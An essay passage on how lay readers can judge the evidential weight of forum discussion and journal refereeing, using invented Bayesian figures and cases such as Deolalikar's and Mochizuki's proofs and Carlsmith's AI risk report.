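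Many forum readers learned about AI risk from the same few writers, so they are often less independent than one would expect from their number. The claim about coherence theorems spread much like the rumor in another of Goldman's examples, which becomes no more credible when more people repeat it after hearing it from the same source.

A forum's regulars are also a self-selected group. Suppose a thousand people read an argument, a hundred find it convincing, and only those hundred stay to discuss it. A newcomer then meets a hundred well-informed people who agree, and never hears from the nine hundred who left. Anderson cites research that people who talk only with those who agree with them tend to develop more extreme opinions. A regular's approval is therefore weaker evidence than an objection from a regular who shares the forum's assumptions, or approval from someone who doesn't share them.

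Journals can have the same problem, since referees from one school of philosophy may also share assumptions. Collecting opinions before people see one another's can reduce the problem, as when the superforecasters individually reviewed Carlsmith's premises before discussing them.

### How much a passed check should change a reader's mind

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of claimed proofs of famous conjectures are correct. A correct proof has a 95% chance of surviving two weeks of scrutiny by specialists, and an incorrect one has a 5% chance. Of 10,000 claims, 100 are correct and 95 of those survive, but so do 495 of the 9,900 incorrect ones. A surviving proof therefore has about a 16% chance of being correct (95 in 590). If a journal considered the same 10,000 claims and accepted 70% of the correct proofs and 5% of the incorrect ones, an accepted proof would have about a 12% chance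 of being correct.

Suppose that 30% of AI risk arguments are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones survive forum discussion. Suppose also that referees would accept 50% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones.

| Check | Chance before | Passes if correct or sound | Passes if not | Ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, two weeks of specialist scrutiny | 1% | 95% | 5% | 19 | 16% |
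| Proof, journal acceptance | 1% | 70% | 5% | 14 | 12% |
| AI risk argument, forum discussion | 30% | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% |
| AI risk argument, refereeing | 30% | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 42% |

The likelihood ratio determines how much a reader should change their estimate. A proof that starts with a 1% chance of being correct has odds of 1 to 99. Surviving two weeks of scrutiny by specialists multiplies those odds by 19, giving 19 to 99, or about 16%. If the mathematician's record justified starting at 10%, the same scrutiny would raise the chance to about 68%. The AI risk arguments end up with higher chances only because they started with higher ones.

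An outsider can't infer from a journal's low acceptance rate how well its referees separate sound arguments from unsound ones. If referees accepted only 5% of sound AI risk arguments and 3% of unsound ones, acceptance would still raise the chance that an argument is sound to 42%, because the ratio of the two rates would be the same.

The results depend heavily on how many bad arguments get through. If no competent specialist reads a claimed proof, perhaps half of the incorrect ones will survive two weeks online, and survival raises the chance of correctness only from 1% to about 2%. Journal acceptance is similarly weak evidence if the editors would accept 35% of incorrect proofs. If forum readers caught 80% of unsound AI risk arguments instead of 40%, a surviving argument would have a 63% chance of being sound, compared with 42% for a refereed one. Nobody has measured these rates, so we can't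 tell from this example which check is better.

An unrefereed argument is different from a rejected one. With the numbers in the table, rejection by referees lowers the chance that an AI risk argument is sound from 30% to 23%. If the argument was never submitted, the change depends on how common submission is in the field. Where most people use journals, 20% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones might never be submitted, and an unsubmitted argument would then have a 12.5% chance of being sound. Where hardly anyone submits, the figures might be 90% and 95%, and the chance would be 29%, close to the original 30%. Anderson illustrates her criteria with climate science, where publishing in journals is normal. Avoiding journals is weaker evidence against a forum writer, although it may become stronger evidence if The Alignment Journal becomes well established.

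An argument that passes both forum discussion and refereeing would have a 49% chance of being sound if the referees judge independently. If they accept whatever the forum accepted, the chance stays at 36%.

All these percentages describe the quality of an argument, not the danger from AI. The conclusion of a sound argument might be that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and the referees' approval would not raise that figure to 42%.

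### Questions a lay reader can ask

Xena describes two opposite mistakes about Lean. Some people think a paper with Lean code must be correct, and others think one bug in Lean makes its approval nearly worthless. People make similar mistakes about refereeing and forum discussion. A reader can avoid both mistakes by finding out what happened during the check, and can ask several useful questions about it without having the expertise to repeat it.

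| Question | Deolalikar's proof | Mochizuki's proof | The claim about coherence theorems, before 2023 | Carlsmith's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked it? | Specialists commenting under their own names | Anonymous referees, then Scholze, Stix and Project LANA | Nobody the writers could point to | Twelve reviewers with published answers, ten of them named |
| Could they have found a fault? | Yes | The critics could. Nobody outside the journal knows about the referees | Anyone who looked up the theorems could have | Yes in the definitions and reasoning, much less so in the estimates |
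| Did they have reason to report it? | Yes, they got public credit | The critics did. The referees' incentives are unclear | Yes, but it was nobody's job to look | Yes, they were there to criticize each step |
| Is the strongest objection public? | Yes | Yes, since 2018 | Only in part | Yes |
| Did the author answer it? | He said so but never showed the repair | At length, but without supplying the missing step | Writers answered related objections | Yes, but large disagreements remain |

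The first three questions help a reader estimate how likely a bad argument was to fail the check. If nobody can say who checked the argument, the reader should assume that a bad one could easily have passed. The last two questions show whether the checkers found a serious problem and what happened next.

A specific objection is more useful than a general dismissal, even to a reader who can't assess either, because the reader can ask another specialist about the specific fault. In a passage quoted in *A Report From Mochizuki*, Mochizuki calls Joshi's preprints "profoundly ignorant" of his theory, a phrase that doesn't identify a fault to ask about. Scholze pointed out a specific fault in the same work.

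When an author answers criticism, the best sign is that the work changes. Anderson gives the example of a reconstruction of temperatures over the past 1,000 years. After critics attacked it, the US National Academy of Sciences found errors but confirmed the main result, and one of its authors published corrected work using better data. Other scientists reached similar results by different methods, but some critics kept alleging fraud regardless. The AI Futures Project also changed its forecasts after criticism, which shows that criticism could affect them, though not that the new forecasts are right.

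Non-specialists can also recognize concessions easily. A reader doesn't need to know any anabelian geometry to see why it matters that Dupuy, while defending Mochizuki, admitted he did not understand a crucial part of the proof. Goldman suggests that if one side keeps rebutting the other's points and isn't rebutted in return, a novice has some reason to think that side knows more. He warns that quick, polished replies are a much weaker sign, because people can learn to debate well.

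### Whether novices can answer these questions

Someone may object that laypeople can't judge even this much, because knowing which specialists are relevant and which objection is strongest seems to require the expertise they lack. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Goldman criticizes, held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind.

Goldman replies that a layperson can have good reasons to trust an expert without knowing the expert's own reasons. A layperson can also have good reasons to stop trusting one. For example, learning that nobody looked up the coherence theorems is a good reason to stop believing what was said about them, even for someone who doesn't understand the mathematics.

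Goldman thinks past predictions may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In 2000 most people could not have checked a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Laypeople can also check old forecasts of what AI would be able to do by now, which gives them some evidence about whom to trust on Carlsmith's first premise. Those forecasts give them much less evidence on his fifth, because nobody has a record of predicting whether AI will permanently disempower humanity.

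The objection is stronger when people want a particular answer. Anderson reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs of supposed climate experts along with their impressive academic credentials. When an expert called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the expert was trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the expert called it a low risk, the figures were 51% and 86%. The credentials were equally good in both cases. Anderson therefore distinguishes being able to judge experts from being inclined to judge them fairly. A reader can partly guard against this bias by asking whether a reviewer would have seemed just as qualified after reaching the opposite conclusion.

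A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money may exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. AI safety researchers need funders to take the danger seriously, while AI companies need customers and regulators to believe their products are safe. A layperson can notice both interests but can't easily tell how much either has distorted the arguments.

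A paper's appearance has also become less useful for judging its quality. Professional typesetting helped persuade people to take Deolalikar's manuscript seriously in 2010. In July 2026, Woit described in *Various and Sundry* a physics paper that claimed to draw conclusions from a new mathematical result. Its author had submitted it less than 15 hours after that result appeared on Twitter, and acknowledged in the text that AI had written nearly all of it. Woit considered the paper worthless, but thought it was not obviously distinguishable from many others in its field.

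Sometimes a layperson can't answer any of the questions. It is then sensible to treat the check as having a ratio close to 1 and stay near the starting estimate, whether the argument appeared in a journal or on a forum.
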